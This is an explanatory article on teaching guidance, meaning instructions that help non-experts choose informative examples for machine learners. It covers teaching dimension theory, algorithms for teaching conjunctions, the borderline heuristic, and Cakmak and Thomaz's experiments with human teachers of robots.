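# Teaching guidance: instructing people to teach robots in algorithmically good ways

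## What is teaching guidance, and why would a person need it?

Teaching guidance is a set of instructions that tells a person which examples to show a machine learning system so that it learns quickly. It is meant for non-specialists, such as someone training a spam filter on their own mailbox or showing a household robot how to fold laundry. The instructions come from machine teaching, a branch of theory concerned with finding the smallest set of examples from which a given learning algorithm would learn a given target. Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz, roboticists then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the idea in the early 2010s.

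Most of these systems use supervised learning. The learner receives examples labelled, for instance, "spam" or "not spam", and has to find a rule that labels new cases correctly. The robotics counterpart is learning from demonstration (LfD), in which a person shows the robot what to do and the robot generalises from the demonstrations. Cakmak (2012), in *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots*, argues that general-purpose robots will need something like this because engineers cannot foresee and program every task an owner may want, such as dragging a toy around for the cat.

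Owners do not know how the robot represents the world. Cakmak imagines a laundry-folding robot that stores each garment as a graph of its shape. Long and short trousers might have the same graph, so demonstrating both would waste the owner's time. The owner may assume that showing the robot how to fold a T-shirt covers sweaters too, when the robot cannot generalise from one to the other. People also forget what they have already shown the robot.

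### Teaching as a problem in its own right

Machine learning uses data to find a model, while in machine teaching the teacher already has the model and looks for data that will produce it in the learner. Examples are often the only way to pass the model on. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes a geologist who can classify rocks but cannot transfer that skill directly to a student, and so chooses rocks to show as examples. A person teaching a robot is in much the same position. They can say whether any particular cup is graspable, but they could not write down the rule in the units the robot uses.

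Zhu and colleagues state the problem as an optimisation over the teaching set $D$:

$$\min_{D}\ \text{TeachingRisk}(\hat\theta) + \eta\,\text{TeachingCost}(D) \quad \text{where } \hat\theta = \text{MachineLearning}(D)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the model the learner ends up with. Teaching risk measures how far that model falls short of what the teacher wanted, teaching cost is usually the number of examples, and $\eta$ sets their relative weight. The formulation includes the learning algorithm, so a teaching set that is good for one learner can be bad for another.

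The paper's example is a straight line through the origin, $y = \theta^* x$. If the learner uses ordinary least squares, one point on the line teaches the slope exactly. If it uses ridge regression, which pulls its estimates towards zero by an amount $\lambda$, the same point teaches a slope that is too shallow. One point still suffices, but the teacher has to place it off the line, at $y = \theta^* x + \lambda\theta^*/x$, to cancel the pull. A teacher who didn't know about the ridge penalty would have no reason to do this.

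### The threshold example

The standard example is a boundary on a line. Suppose 999 objects are lined up from hardest to easiest to grasp, and at some point in the row they change from not graspable to graspable. That boundary has 1,000 possible positions, including the two ends of the row.

If the examples arrive at random, the learner has to wait for two objects that happen to be very close to the boundary. In the continuous version of the problem, Zhu and colleagues estimate that reaching an error of 0.001 takes around 1,000 examples.

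A learner that chooses its own questions does far better. It asks first about object 500, then about the middle of the positions that remain. Each answer eliminates about half of them, so ten questions are enough to narrow 1,000 positions to one. This is binary search, the simplest case of active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples are labelled.

A teacher who knows that the boundary lies between objects 637 and 638 can show object 637 as not graspable and object 638 as graspable. Only one boundary position fits both examples. Two examples would also be enough for a row of a million objects, where the active learner would need twenty questions.

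The teacher needs fewer examples only because they already know the boundary and can report it, while an active learner has to find it by asking questions. Cakmak notes that an active learner can never learn from fewer examples than an optimal teacher would give. The teacher could always provide the same examples the learner was going to ask about.

### The teaching dimension

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, turned this into a general measure. A concept is a rule that labels every possible example positive or negative, and a concept class $C$ is the set of rules that the learner considers possible. As examples arrive, the learner discards every concept that contradicts one of them; the survivors form the version space. Teaching succeeds when only the target is left. Write $T(c)$ for the set of all example sequences that leave $c$ as the sole survivor, and $|\tau|$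 for the length of a sequence $\tau$. The teaching dimension is then

$$TD(C) = \max_{c \in C}\ \min_{\tau \in T(c)} |\tau|$$

In words, take the shortest sequence that identifies each concept, and report the length for the concept that needs the most. For thresholds the answer is 2. (A boundary at either end of the row needs only one example. If even the least graspable object counts as graspable, then they all do.)

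Even a good teacher may need many examples. Goldman and Kearns construct a class in which either every object is positive or exactly one is negative. Suppose there are 1,000 objects. If one is negative, the teacher only has to show that object, but if all are positive, the teacher must show all 1,000, because each positive example rules out only the possibility that its object is the negative one. How much good teaching can reduce the number of examples therefore depends heavily on what the learner considers possible.

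The definition also has to exclude cheating. A teacher and a learner could number the concepts and the examples in advance and then communicate concept 12 by showing example 12, whatever its label. *Matching based Parameters* (Simon and Telle, 2026), which compares several newer relatives of the teaching dimension, calls such arrangements "coding tricks". Goldman and Kearns rule them out by requiring the sequence to work for any learner whose hypothesis agrees with all the examples seen so far. Their teacher therefore needs to know which concepts the learner considers, but not the details of its algorithm. The guarantee does not cover ridge regression, which does not fit its data exactly, so a teacher of that learner does need those details.

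### From optimal teachers to instructions

The optimal teacher in these results knows both the target and how the learner works. In practice, the robot's owner knows what they want it to learn, while its designer knows the algorithm. Teaching guidance is a way to pass the designer's knowledge to the owner.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, define teaching guidance as instructions meant to steer a teacher towards the most informative examples for a particular learner. Guidance is therefore specific to a learner but independent of the particular concept the person wants to teach. Later in the article, they tie guidance more precisely to a learning algorithm together with a concept class, but under either definition the designer writes it once per learner.

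For the threshold learner, guidance could tell the teacher to show the object that only just counts as graspable, then the one that only just fails. This advice is right wherever the boundary lies, and it could be reworded for teaching the difference between ripe and unripe fruit. Zhu and colleagues similarly observe that a system can describe the form of the best teaching set without any information about the person's target. For instance, it can tell the user that to teach a threshold of 0.3, they could give a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

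Cakmak and Thomaz think that, for the learners they studied, explaining the algorithm and letting people work out the rest would be a poor use of time. Explaining version spaces to a casual user is slow, and deriving the optimal teaching strategy from the explanation is hard even for a theoretician. Cakmak compares this to dog training. Professionals study how dogs learn, but most owners watch a video that tells them what to do, and many of them manage to train the dog. She adds that robot users will need some instructions anyway, if only on how to mark the start and end of a demonstration, so a few lines about which examples to give add little to what they have to read.

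### How people teach when nobody tells them how

People need teaching guidance only if they don't already teach the way the theory recommends. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested this on the threshold problem in *How Do Humans Teach*. They recruited 31 people on the University of Wisconsin's Madison campus and gave them photographs of everyday objects. Each participant arranged the photographs along a ruler by graspability, from a toothbrush at one end to a building at the other, and wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each. They then taught the distinction to a humanoid robot by holding up photographs and saying the labels, with instructions to use as few photographs as they felt necessary. Participants did not know that the robot only followed movement with its gaze and learned nothing.

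Two cards would have been enough to teach a learner that considered only position on the ruler. People used about eight on average, and the longest sequence had 15. Twenty participants began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable, and five with some other object. Nobody began at or near the boundary, and disagreement about what is graspable cannot explain this, because each person's own ratings and labels defined the boundary.

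People varied more in what they did after the first card. Khan and colleagues classed 14 sequences as an "extreme" strategy, which starts at the two ends and works inwards, and 14 as a "linear" one, which sweeps along the row. The other three contained only positive examples. The extreme strategy was therefore not the majority choice, although later summaries sometimes describe it that way. The sorting rule was crude, mostly based on whether the first two labels differed, so the split between the two strategies is less certain than the finding that nobody used the boundary strategy.

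They also report that positive-only teaching was more common among participants who could describe the objects freely (3 of 16) than among those who could say only the label (0 of 15), p = .04. That result is fragile because the reported statistic matches a likelihood-ratio test, while Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives a two-sided p of about .23.

When the experimenters asked participants why they had not started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why that might be sensible. People represent a toothbrush by many features, such as colour, material and shape, and may assume that the robot does too. Such a learner has to discover which feature matters as well as where the boundary lies.

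Their model gives the learner $d$ features, each running from 0 to 1, with the true boundary at ½ on one of them. The learner picks at random among all single-feature thresholds that fit the examples so far. After one positive and one negative example, each feature contributes an interval of surviving thresholds. Those on irrelevant features are useless, with an error rate of ½, and the teacher in the model does not control them. Those on the relevant feature range from perfect to poor. If $c$ is the total length of the irrelevant intervals, the positive example that minimises expected error sits at

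$$a = \frac{\sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c + 1}{2}$$

and the negative one at $1 - a$. With no irrelevant features $c$ is zero and both examples belong at the boundary, as the teaching dimension recommends. With ten features $c$ averages 3 and $a$ is already 0.94. The far-apart pair wins because it leaves a wide interval of roughly right thresholds to compete with the many useless ones. As more examples arrive, the irrelevant features stop fitting the labels, $c$ shrinks, and the best examples move in towards the boundary.

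This account is elegant, but it changes the teacher's goal from exact identification in as few examples as possible, as in the classical model, to minimising expected error after every step. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that many features alone would not make the classical model predict the extreme strategy. The fit to the human data is qualitative, and $d$ is left free. A more mundane explanation is also possible. Some participants' labels could be out of order near their boundaries, and a teacher who is unsure of her own boundary has good reason to avoid examples close to it.

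The model predicts that people should start at the boundary when there are no irrelevant features. An experiment in Cakmak's thesis comes close to testing this. Participants taught a threshold between "snake eggs" and "bird eggs", drawn as shapes that ranged from spiky to smooth according to a single number. Two of the 20 people who received no guidance started with the optimal pair. This counts somewhat against the many-features explanation, although viewers may still see several features in a shape controlled by one number.

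Cakmak and Thomaz think that human teaching suits human learners. Starting with clear cases and moving to hard ones is a recognised way to teach people, and some algorithms benefit from it too. Unguided teaching was also rarely optimal in their own experiments, but they note that the same examples may well be optimal for some other learner, so the problem is a mismatch between teacher and learner.

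### Two other ways to close the gap

One could instead change the learner, which would ask nothing of the user. Khan and colleagues hoped their findings would inspire learning agents that accommodate the way people naturally teach. In the threshold problem, however, this approach is limited, because a teacher who starts with the two extreme objects shows the same pair, with the same labels, for every boundary between them. No redesign of the learner can extract the boundary's location from those two examples. A redesigned learner might make better use of later examples, but someone eventually has to choose examples near the boundary.

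The alternative is active learning, in which the learner asks questions and the person doesn't have to choose examples. In the threshold case, this takes ten questions instead of two well-chosen examples, because it largely ignores what the person knows about the answer. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* (2011) combines the two approaches by pairing good teaching with a learner that makes queries. Guidance by itself leaves the choice of examples to the person and doesn't change the algorithm, so it works only if the designer can describe the optimal teacher's behaviour in words that an untrained person can act on.

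## How does a teaching algorithm become instructions a person can follow?

Cakmak and Thomaz started with a learner for which theorists had already found the optimal teacher. It learns conjunctions, which are rules that hold only when every relevant feature has the right value. Their main example is "angry face", a rule about cartoon faces with 16 features, each with two possible values. A face is angry if the outer ends of its brows are raised and its mouth turns down. The other 14 features are irrelevant.

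Goldman and Kearns had worked out the shortest way to teach any rule of this kind:

1. Show a positive example.
2. Show another positive example in which every irrelevant feature has the opposite value.
3. For each relevant feature, show a negative example that differs from one of the positives in that feature alone.

For a concept $c_r$ with $r$ relevant features, in the class $C_n$ of conjunctions over $n$ features, the number of examples is

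$$TD(c_r, C_n) = \min(n+1,\ r+2)$$

Usually that means two positive examples and $r$ negative ones. If every feature is relevant, step 2 has nothing to reverse and the teacher skips it, which leaves $n+1$. Angry face therefore takes four examples. "Humpty Dumpty", a face category with eight relevant features out of 16, takes ten. (A table in Cakmak's thesis gives five examples for a smaller Humpty Dumpty, with four relevant features out of eight. The formula gives six, and so does the sequence she draws.)

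### Counting the hypotheses

The learner starts with three possibilities for each feature: the rule requires one value, requires the other, or ignores the feature. With 16 features, that makes $3^{16}$ possible conjunctions, about 43 million.

The first angry face eliminates most of the hypotheses, because the correct rule can't require a value that this face lacks. The rule must either require each feature as shown or ignore it, so $2^{16}$, or 65,536, hypotheses remain. The second angry face has the opposite value on all 14 irrelevant features. The learner has now seen both values of each in angry faces, so the rule can't require either. Only the brows and the mouth are still in doubt, which leaves four hypotheses: both matter, only the brows matter, only the mouth matters, or neither does.

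The third example is the second face with its brows reversed, and its label is "not angry". This face would be angry if only the mouth mattered or if nothing did, so the label rules out both hypotheses. The fourth example restores the brows and reverses the mouth. It rules out the hypothesis that only the brows matter, leaving only the correct rule.

Cakmak and Thomaz's simulated robot labels a face only when all the surviving hypotheses agree on it, and otherwise answers "Not sure". The last column below shows how many of the 65,536 possible faces it could label after each example.

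| Example | Hypotheses left | Faces the robot can label |
|---|---|---|
| First angry face | 65,536 | 1 |
| Second angry face, 14 irrelevant features reversed | 4 | 16,384 |
| Non-angry face, only the brows wrong | 2 | 49,152 |
| Non-angry face, only the mouth wrong | 1 | 65,536 |

For a concept with three relevant features out of six, the same count gives sizes of 64, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Their average is 15.8, which matches the value Cakmak lists in her thesis for an optimal teacher.

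Goldman and Kearns also prove that nothing shorter would work. With only one positive example, the learner could not exclude a rule that accepts that example and nothing else. If the teacher gave only $r-1$ negative examples, each would have the wrong value on at least one relevant feature. A rule that checks just one such feature for each negative example would reject all the negatives and accept all the positives, so the learner could not rule it out. But it would use at most $r-1$ features, so it would not be the target.

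### Why the positives should differ and the negatives should be close

The second angry face rules out most of the hypotheses that remain after the first. Each irrelevant feature that the teacher reverses halves the number of hypotheses, and the teacher can reverse all 14 in one example. A more cautious teacher might reverse them one at a time, which takes 14 further angry faces instead of one, and 17 examples altogether. Cakmak and Thomaz saw many unguided participants do this. They suggest that it would make sense with a human learner, who might not keep track of everything that changed between two faces.

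A negative example, such as a changed face that is no longer angry, shows the learner only that at least one of the changes mattered. If the teacher follows the first angry face with its complete opposite, labelled "not angry", the learner can rule out only one of 65,536 hypotheses, the one in which no feature matters. A negative example that reverses $k$ of the features still in doubt removes a fraction $1/2^k$ of the remaining hypotheses. The best choice is therefore $k=1$, called a near-miss, which removes half of them.

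Goldman and Kearns follow the same pattern to teach a rectangle on a grid. Their teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples, then, for each corner, one point just outside it in each dimension as a negative example. The positives are as far apart as possible, and the negatives are as close to the rectangle as possible. This takes six examples on a two-dimensional grid and $2+2d$ in $d$ dimensions.

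The angry-face advice would waste examples if the learner were being taught a disjunction, which is a rule that holds when any one of several features has the right value. Goldman and Kearns note that their result applies to disjunctions with the positive and negative examples swapped, so the teacher should vary the negatives and choose positives that only just qualify.

### Putting the steps into words

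Cakmak and Thomaz first tried to get people to use the optimal strategy in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*. According to Cakmak's thesis, the participants taught "ice-cream", a toy assembled from parts, to a simulated robot. They were asked to show an ice-cream, then change everything that didn't matter for ice-cream and show another. Next, they were to show objects that differed from an ice-cream by a single property, changing "the properties that matter one-by-one".

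Most participants managed the positive examples, but with the negative ones people made a mistake that the instructions had not ruled out. They changed a single relevant property, as instructed, but then gave that same property another wrong value instead of moving on to the next property. If colour mattered, for example, this would mean showing the object in one wrong colour and then in another. The second example would add nothing, because the first already teaches the learner that colour matters.

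Cakmak revised the text for the face experiments. "Positive example" became "angry face", and irrelevant features became properties that "don't matter". Each step now names the face to start from:

- Configure an angry face and show it.
- Starting from that face, reverse everything that doesn't matter, and show the result.
- Starting from the second face, reverse one property that matters, and show the result as a face that is not angry.
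- Put that property back to its right value, then do the same with the next one that matters.

The text also describes the face the teacher should see after each change. The first is an angry face as different as possible from the previous one, and the next is a non-angry face one property away from being angry. The text for the Humpty Dumpty concept is the same except for the category name.

The instruction to put the property back is essential. Suppose a teacher has shown a face with the wrong brows and then reverses the mouth without restoring the brows. Both remaining hypotheses already reject that face, so the example is wasted. Mistakes with the irrelevant features are harmless by this stage, because the second angry face has already removed them from consideration. The step is therefore stricter than it needs to be about 14 features, while the one property that the teacher must restore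 is easy to forget. (Participants who reported trouble following the guidance all pointed to the negative examples.)

The effect of the new wording alone is hard to judge. The faces have only two values per feature, so nobody could have repeated the earlier mistake of trying a second wrong value, whatever instructions they were given.

The interface also showed teachers what matters to the robot, which the instructions don't specify. It listed all the features on the screen, highlighted the relevant ones and labelled each face automatically. A robot's owner doesn't know which properties the robot records, so they could not "reverse everything that doesn't matter" unless the designer provided something similar.

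### When there is no algorithm to translate

Conjunctions are convenient because the teacher can read the optimal examples off the rule itself. For an arbitrary concept class, the teacher has to search for the fewest examples that together rule out every wrong concept. Goldman and Kearns show that this is the minimum set cover problem, a standard computer science problem of covering a list of objects with as few of the available sets as possible. Here the objects are the wrong concepts, and each example corresponds to the set of concepts it eliminates.

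Set cover is NP-hard, so no one knows an algorithm that solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. Goldman and Kearns showed that the teaching problem remains NP-hard even if each example is positive for at most three concepts. They left open whether it becomes easier when the concepts have a short natural description, as conjunctions do. Servedio (2001) showed in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that a short description doesn't guarantee this. The teacher's problem is NP-hard for intersections of two halfspaces, where each concept is the region on the correct side of two flat boundaries. Servedio also found that some classes of short logical formulas have an exponential teaching dimension, so even a teacher with unlimited computing power would have far too many examples to show.

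A greedy teacher can approximate the smallest set of examples by repeatedly picking the one that rules out the most remaining concepts, until only the target is left. This takes at most a logarithmic factor more examples than the minimum. If there are too many concepts to list, the teacher can instead pick whichever example most improves the learner's accuracy.

A computer can follow this procedure, but it is useless as advice to a person. For example, one of Cakmak and Thomaz's later experiments uses 25 pictures of polar bears and 25 of other animals. The learner is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores the labelled pictures it has seen and gives a new picture the label of the most similar one. It measures similarity by comparing 2,688 numbers that describe the colours in each picture. In the version of the greedy algorithm in Cakmak's thesis, the teacher begins by trying every pair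 of one polar bear picture and one picture of another animal. For each of the 625 pairs, the teacher would have to work out how a robot trained on that pair would label the other 48 pictures. The instruction "Show whichever picture would help the robot most" describes the algorithm correctly, but it doesn't tell the person how to find that picture.

A designer can run the greedy algorithm in advance and look for a describable pattern in the examples it selects. Cakmak, who says she doesn't intend teachers to run the algorithm themselves, did this for a system that had to distinguish the Greek letter alpha, drawn with a mouse, from six other letters. With two examples, the lowest error the algorithm could reach was about 0.13, and 13 pairs reached it. The non-alphas she shows from those pairs look a lot like alphas.

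### The borderline heuristic

MacGregor studied the order in which to present examples, ranking them by how much each one improved the match between the learner's current model and the true one. Examples that resembled both categories ranked above typical ones, so he proposed a simpler ranking by distance from the boundary between the categories. Cakmak and Thomaz call their version the borderline heuristic.

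Let $x_i$ be an example with label $y_i$ in a finite pool of labelled examples, and let $d$ measure how different two examples are. The heuristic gives each example the score

$$h(x_i, y_i) = \min_{j\,:\,y_j \neq y_i} d(x_i, x_j)$$

An example's score is its distance to the nearest example of the opposite class, so a low score means that the example is close to the border between the classes. A computational teacher scores the whole pool, shows the example with the lowest score, removes it and continues with the next lowest.

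Suppose a pool contains negative examples at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.45 on a line and positive ones at 0.55 and 0.9. The examples at 0.45 and 0.55 come first because each is 0.1 from the nearest example of the other class. The example at 0.3 is next, at a distance of 0.25, followed by those at 0.1 and 0.9, each at a distance of 0.45. An optimal teacher of a threshold would also choose the pair at 0.45 and 0.55.

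In the picture experiment, the heuristic is close to optimal. Two pictures happen to be enough to teach the whole distinction, because every polar bear is closer to one of them and every other animal is closer to the other. The greedy teacher finds this pair immediately, while the borderline teacher doesn't because these pictures aren't the most borderline ones. After a few more examples, though, the borderline teacher's learner does nearly as well.

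An example in Zhu and colleagues' overview helps explain this. A support vector machine is a classifier that places its boundary midway between the closest examples of the two classes. Two examples with opposite labels teach it the target boundary exactly, however far apart they are, if the boundary bisects the line between them at a right angle. A teacher who could place examples this precisely wouldn't need borderline ones, but people can't. On a line, if two examples with opposite labels are 0.01 apart, any boundary the learner draws between them is within 0.01 of the right place, even if the right place isn't midway between them. Advising people to choose examples near the boundary is therefore sensible mainly because it works even when they place examples imprecisely.

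Cakmak and Thomaz describe the heuristic as a generalisation of the conjunction algorithm, because the negative examples in that algorithm are as close as possible to being positive. This is true of the negatives, but the formula gives very little guidance on choosing positives. Suppose $d$ is the number of features on which two faces differ. Reversing the brows of any angry face makes it non-angry, so every angry face scores 1 and the formula cannot rank them. The advice to make the positives very different from each other comes from the conjunction algorithm itself.

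Even for negative examples, the usefulness of advice to look for near-misses depends on the concept. Two thirds of all non-angry faces are near-misses, with exactly one relevant feature wrong, so someone choosing at random would often show one. For the 16-feature Humpty Dumpty, about 3 per cent of negative examples are near-misses. The advice should therefore make more difference when many features are relevant.

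### What the heuristic leaves to the teacher

The instructions based on the heuristic are shorter than the algorithmic ones. For angry face, participants were told to vary the angry faces as much as possible and make the others "almost" angry. For polar bears, they were told to choose varied pictures for both categories and to prefer those that are easy to confuse with the other category. The instructions also explained that the robot looks at the colours in a picture, so that people could judge which pictures it would confuse. For alphas, participants were asked for varied, borderline alphas and for non-alphas that were "near-misses". A person can use the same description to draw a new gesture from scratch, whereas the computational teacher needs a finished pool of examples to rank.

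Asking for variety compensates for a weakness of the formula. The teacher scores every example in advance, regardless of what the learner has already seen, so two almost identical borderline pictures can appear in a row. The ranking can also favour one class, so in the picture experiment Cakmak and Thomaz had the computational teacher rank the classes separately and alternate between them.

Algorithmic guidance specifies which example comes first, how many to give and when to stop. Cakmak and Thomaz expected heuristic guidance to work less well because it specifies none of these. They recommend algorithmic guidance wherever an optimal algorithm exists.

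For the face learner, order is the least important of the three. The teacher could show both near-misses straight after the first angry face and save the second angry face for last. The number of hypotheses would then go from 65,536 to 32,768, 16,384 and finally 1. Before the last example, the robot could reject every face with the wrong brows or the wrong mouth, which is three quarters of them. Among the rest, it would be sure only of the angry face it had seen. The second angry face would settle the others, and the robot would end up with the same rule. Zhu and colleagues point out that order doesn't matter for any learner that treats its examples as a set.

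The number of examples and their coverage matter more. A teacher could show five non-angry faces with the right brows and the wrong mouth. Each is almost angry, as instructed, but together they don't show the learner whether the brows matter. The algorithm prevents this by requiring one near-miss for each relevant feature. The polar-bear instructions at least call for variety among the negatives, but the angry-face instructions call for it only among the positives.

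The heuristic also gives the teacher no way to know when the robot has learned the concept, whereas the algorithm ends with the last relevant feature. Some participants who received the heuristic version for faces complained that they could not tell how many to show or when the task was over. The designer has no exact answer for a nearest-neighbour classifier, because another example can always shift the boundary a little. The teacher has to decide what is good enough, probably by testing the robot on new cases.

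## Do the instructions make people better teachers of classifiers?

### Unguided teaching of a robot

Cakmak and Thomaz began in 2010 by finding out how well people teach a robot without advice. Each of 24 participants taught Simon, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms, face to face at a table covered with 24 paper shapes that differed in colour, form and size. The participant put two shapes together in front of Simon and either told Simon whether they made a house or asked Simon whether they did. A house had a pink triangle on top and a square underneath, while the two sizes and the colour of the square didn't matter. With three relevant features out of six, an optimal teacher needs five examples.

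Simon eliminated hypotheses much as the face learner did, but it guessed more readily. It took a majority vote among the remaining hypotheses and answered "I don't know" only when they disagreed strongly. It could therefore classify every object correctly even while some wrong hypotheses remained, so Cakmak and Thomaz measured both whether all of Simon's answers were correct and whether the teacher had ruled out every hypothesis except the true concept.

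Participants continued until they thought Simon had learned the concept or had stopped making progress. Fourteen of the 24 got Simon to classify everything correctly, but only six ruled out every wrong hypothesis. Those six used 10.7 examples on average, about twice the minimum, or 19 turns counting their test questions.

The 24 people did some things well. Twenty-two started with a house, and the group averaged about four positive examples for every six negative ones, the optimal ratio. But they changed too little between positive examples, and only two people showed a house that ruled out all three irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could have been. The rest either changed too many things at once or taught Simon nothing new.

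### The first test of the instructions

For the second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz recruited 20 people to teach a simulated Simon on a screen. Everyone first taught "house" with no advice, then "ice cream", a circle on top of a yellow triangle. Before teaching "ice cream", ten people were told only to use as few examples and questions as possible. The other ten received the optimal strategy in plain words, and the experimenter repeated it and answered their questions. A reminder stayed on the screen.

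| | House, no advice (20 people) | Ice cream, "as few as possible" (10) | Ice cream, optimal strategy (10) | Optimal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers who ruled out every wrong hypothesis | 8 | 2 | 3 | – |
| Teachers whose robot classified everything correctly | 18 | 7 | 9 | – |
| Hypotheses left, average over first five examples | 41.3 | 26.2 | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| F-score, average over first five examples | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
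| Hypotheses left at the end | 2.1 | 8.1 | 2.0 | 1 |

(The F-score combines the share of real ice creams that the robot recognises with the share of its "ice cream" answers that are right. A perfect score is 1.)

The people who received the strategy taught much faster at the start, but their final results were no better. Only three of the ten ruled out every wrong hypothesis, compared with eight of 20 who taught without advice, and only one person taught the concept in the minimum five examples.

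The evidence for the faster start is reasonable but not strong. Cakmak and Thomaz ran ten tests comparing the two ice-cream groups, and five, all on measures of speed, were significant. None of the five would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, but all five differences are in the same direction. Comparisons with the "house" column are less reliable because everyone taught ice cream second, after some practice.

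Most of the early gain came from the second positive example. Seven of the ten changed everything that didn't matter and showed another ice cream. After two ideal positive examples, eight hypotheses remain. They split four to four on an object with one relevant property wrong, and a tie counts as "not an ice cream" in the F-score. The optimal average of 0.82 can be reproduced only on that assumption. A teacher can therefore reach a perfect F-score without giving any negative examples, so the score doesn't depend on the part of the strategy that people found hard.

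That part was the negative examples, which the strategy improved in one respect and made worse in another. Without advice, about 20 per cent of all the examples people gave were informative near-misses, and about 21 per cent were negatives that differed from the concept in too many ways. With the strategy, the near-misses rose to about 34 per cent and the overly different negatives fell to 3 per cent. But negatives that taught the robot nothing also rose, from 19 to 34 per cent, because people who understood that they should change only one feature then changed the same one again. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* reports that most people lost track of which features they had already varied. Some stopped early, while others went back to testing the robot until they found an object it was unsure about.

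People following the strategy took 18 seconds on average for each example or question, compared with about 11 in the group that was trying to be brief. The strategy still saved time overall because people needed fewer turns. Cakmak and Thomaz estimate that people using it took 56 seconds to get the robot to classify perfectly, compared with 80 seconds for the brief group. Cakmak's thesis gives 98 seconds for the brief group instead of 80. Both estimates leave out people whose robot never classified perfectly.

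Asking people to be brief didn't help them choose better examples. Their mix of good and bad examples hardly changed, and some stopped too soon, so their robots ended with eight hypotheses on average. This matters for the later experiments, where the unguided teachers also had a reason to be brief.

### Step-by-step guidance on the web

Cakmak and Thomaz then ran larger experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first used the cartoon faces and the revised steps. Participants read that a robot called R2D2 was going to another planet to deliver medicine to certain people and would have to recognise them by their faces. Each of the 160 participants taught one concept, either angry face or Humpty Dumpty, in a version with either 16 or eight features. Half of them received the step-by-step guidance, so there were 20 people for each combination of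 concept, version and guidance condition.

People taught much better with guidance. Of the 80 people who received it, 41 gave examples that uniquely identified the concept, compared with 17 of the 80 who didn't. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (a chi-squared test on the counts gives 15.6, p < .001). Seventeen guided teachers gave an optimal sequence of examples, compared with one unguided teacher. The guided teachers' robots had an average accuracy of 0.82 after the number of examples an optimal teacher would need, and the unguided teachers' robots had 0.39. Cakmak and Thomaz report t(158) = −7.98 for this comparison. The published averages and standard deviations imply a slightly larger magnitude, about 8.6, but the conclusion is the same.

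Guided teachers also finished sooner and asked the robot fewer questions. Their robots were still more accurate when teaching ended, for all four concepts.

The unguided group isn't an entirely neutral comparison, however. Cakmak and Thomaz promised its members extra pay for training the best robot with the fewest examples. Cakmak's thesis treats this condition as equivalent to the "as few as possible" group from the earlier experiment, some of whose members stopped too early. The incentive may also have lowered the unguided teachers' final results here, although they still gave more examples on average than the guided teachers. This problem affects the comparison at a fixed number of examples less, and the gap there is very wide.

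Many unguided teachers had part of the right idea. When asked to describe their approach, 18 of the 80 gave at least two steps of the optimal algorithm, and two described all of it. One of those two was the person who taught optimally, so that result wasn't luck. Another 16 mentioned testing the robot, and a common approach was to show it a face only after it had answered "Not sure". This is a sensible but slow way to find gaps in what the robot has learned.

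The gap between guided and unguided teachers was wider for concepts with more relevant features. Near-misses are much rarer for these concepts, and people seldom find them unless told to look.

### Why most guided teachers still made mistakes

Only 17 of the 80 guided teachers followed the steps perfectly, yet 57 said that they had no problems. At least 40 people therefore made a mistake without noticing, or at least without mentioning it. (Cakmak's thesis has 51 people reporting no problems. It seems to count only the answers on which both coders independently agreed, while the 2014 article gives the figures they settled on after discussion.)

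The interface made mistakes easy to miss. It labelled every face correctly, and the robot answered each example with "hmm...", whether or not it had learned anything. A teacher could discover a wasted example only by testing the robot, and guided teachers did less testing.

Fourteen people reported trouble with the negative examples. One wrote that "readjusting the face to the original state was difficult", and another found it hard to remember which properties they had already switched. Cakmak and Thomaz conclude that people understood the instructions but couldn't hold enough in memory. The teacher has to remember what the last positive face looked like and which relevant properties they have already switched. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest an interface that keeps earlier examples and lets the teacher start from one of them, or letting the robot ask about the relevant features.

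The effect of a mistake depends on its kind and can be calculated from the learner's rules. Humpty Dumpty has 16 features, eight of them relevant. If the teacher gives two perfect positive examples and then forgets one of the eight near-misses, the robot can still label 99.6 per cent of all faces. If the teacher gives all eight negatives without restoring the properties already changed, the robot can label only about half of all faces. Only the first negative helps, because the other seven still contain the first wrong property. On angry face, which has two relevant features, either mistake leaves the robot able to label three quarters of all faces.

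This helps explain how average accuracy could be 0.82 when barely half the guided teachers taught the concept uniquely. Some of the others left only small gaps. But while guidance worked very well for many people, it worked badly for a few. The standard deviation was 0.31, which, with an average that high, is possible only if some robots scored about 0.3 or lower.

Guided teachers were further from optimal with 16 features than with eight. Cakmak and Thomaz suspect that changing features one by one becomes unmanageable as the number of features grows. That can't be the full explanation for angry face, which needs exactly two near-misses in both versions. Making the second angry face, however, takes 14 changes instead of six. Missing one of those changes leaves the robot unable to classify an eighth of all faces with certainty, even if the teacher then gives both near-misses correctly.

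Memory also can't explain every failure. In the experiment with snake eggs and bird eggs from Cakmak's thesis, the guidance had only two steps: show the bird egg that is closest to being a snake egg, then the snake egg that is closest to being a bird egg. Participants had a picture of the spikiest bird egg, and the label on the button changed as they moved along the range of shapes. Even so, only five of the 20 guided teachers gave the optimal pair, compared with two of the 20 unguided ones. A difference that size could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p = .41).

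Choosing the optimal pair is a strict standard, though, because with 100 shapes a teacher could miss the right egg by one click and add almost no error. Average error after two examples is a fairer measure, and on it the guided teachers did somewhat better, though the difference just missed significance (p = .058). Sixteen of the 20 unguided teachers eventually brought the error down to zero, using 5.4 examples on average. The 2014 article doesn't include this experiment, so its statement that guidance helped "across all of our experiments" leaves out the weakest result.

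### A rule of thumb instead of steps

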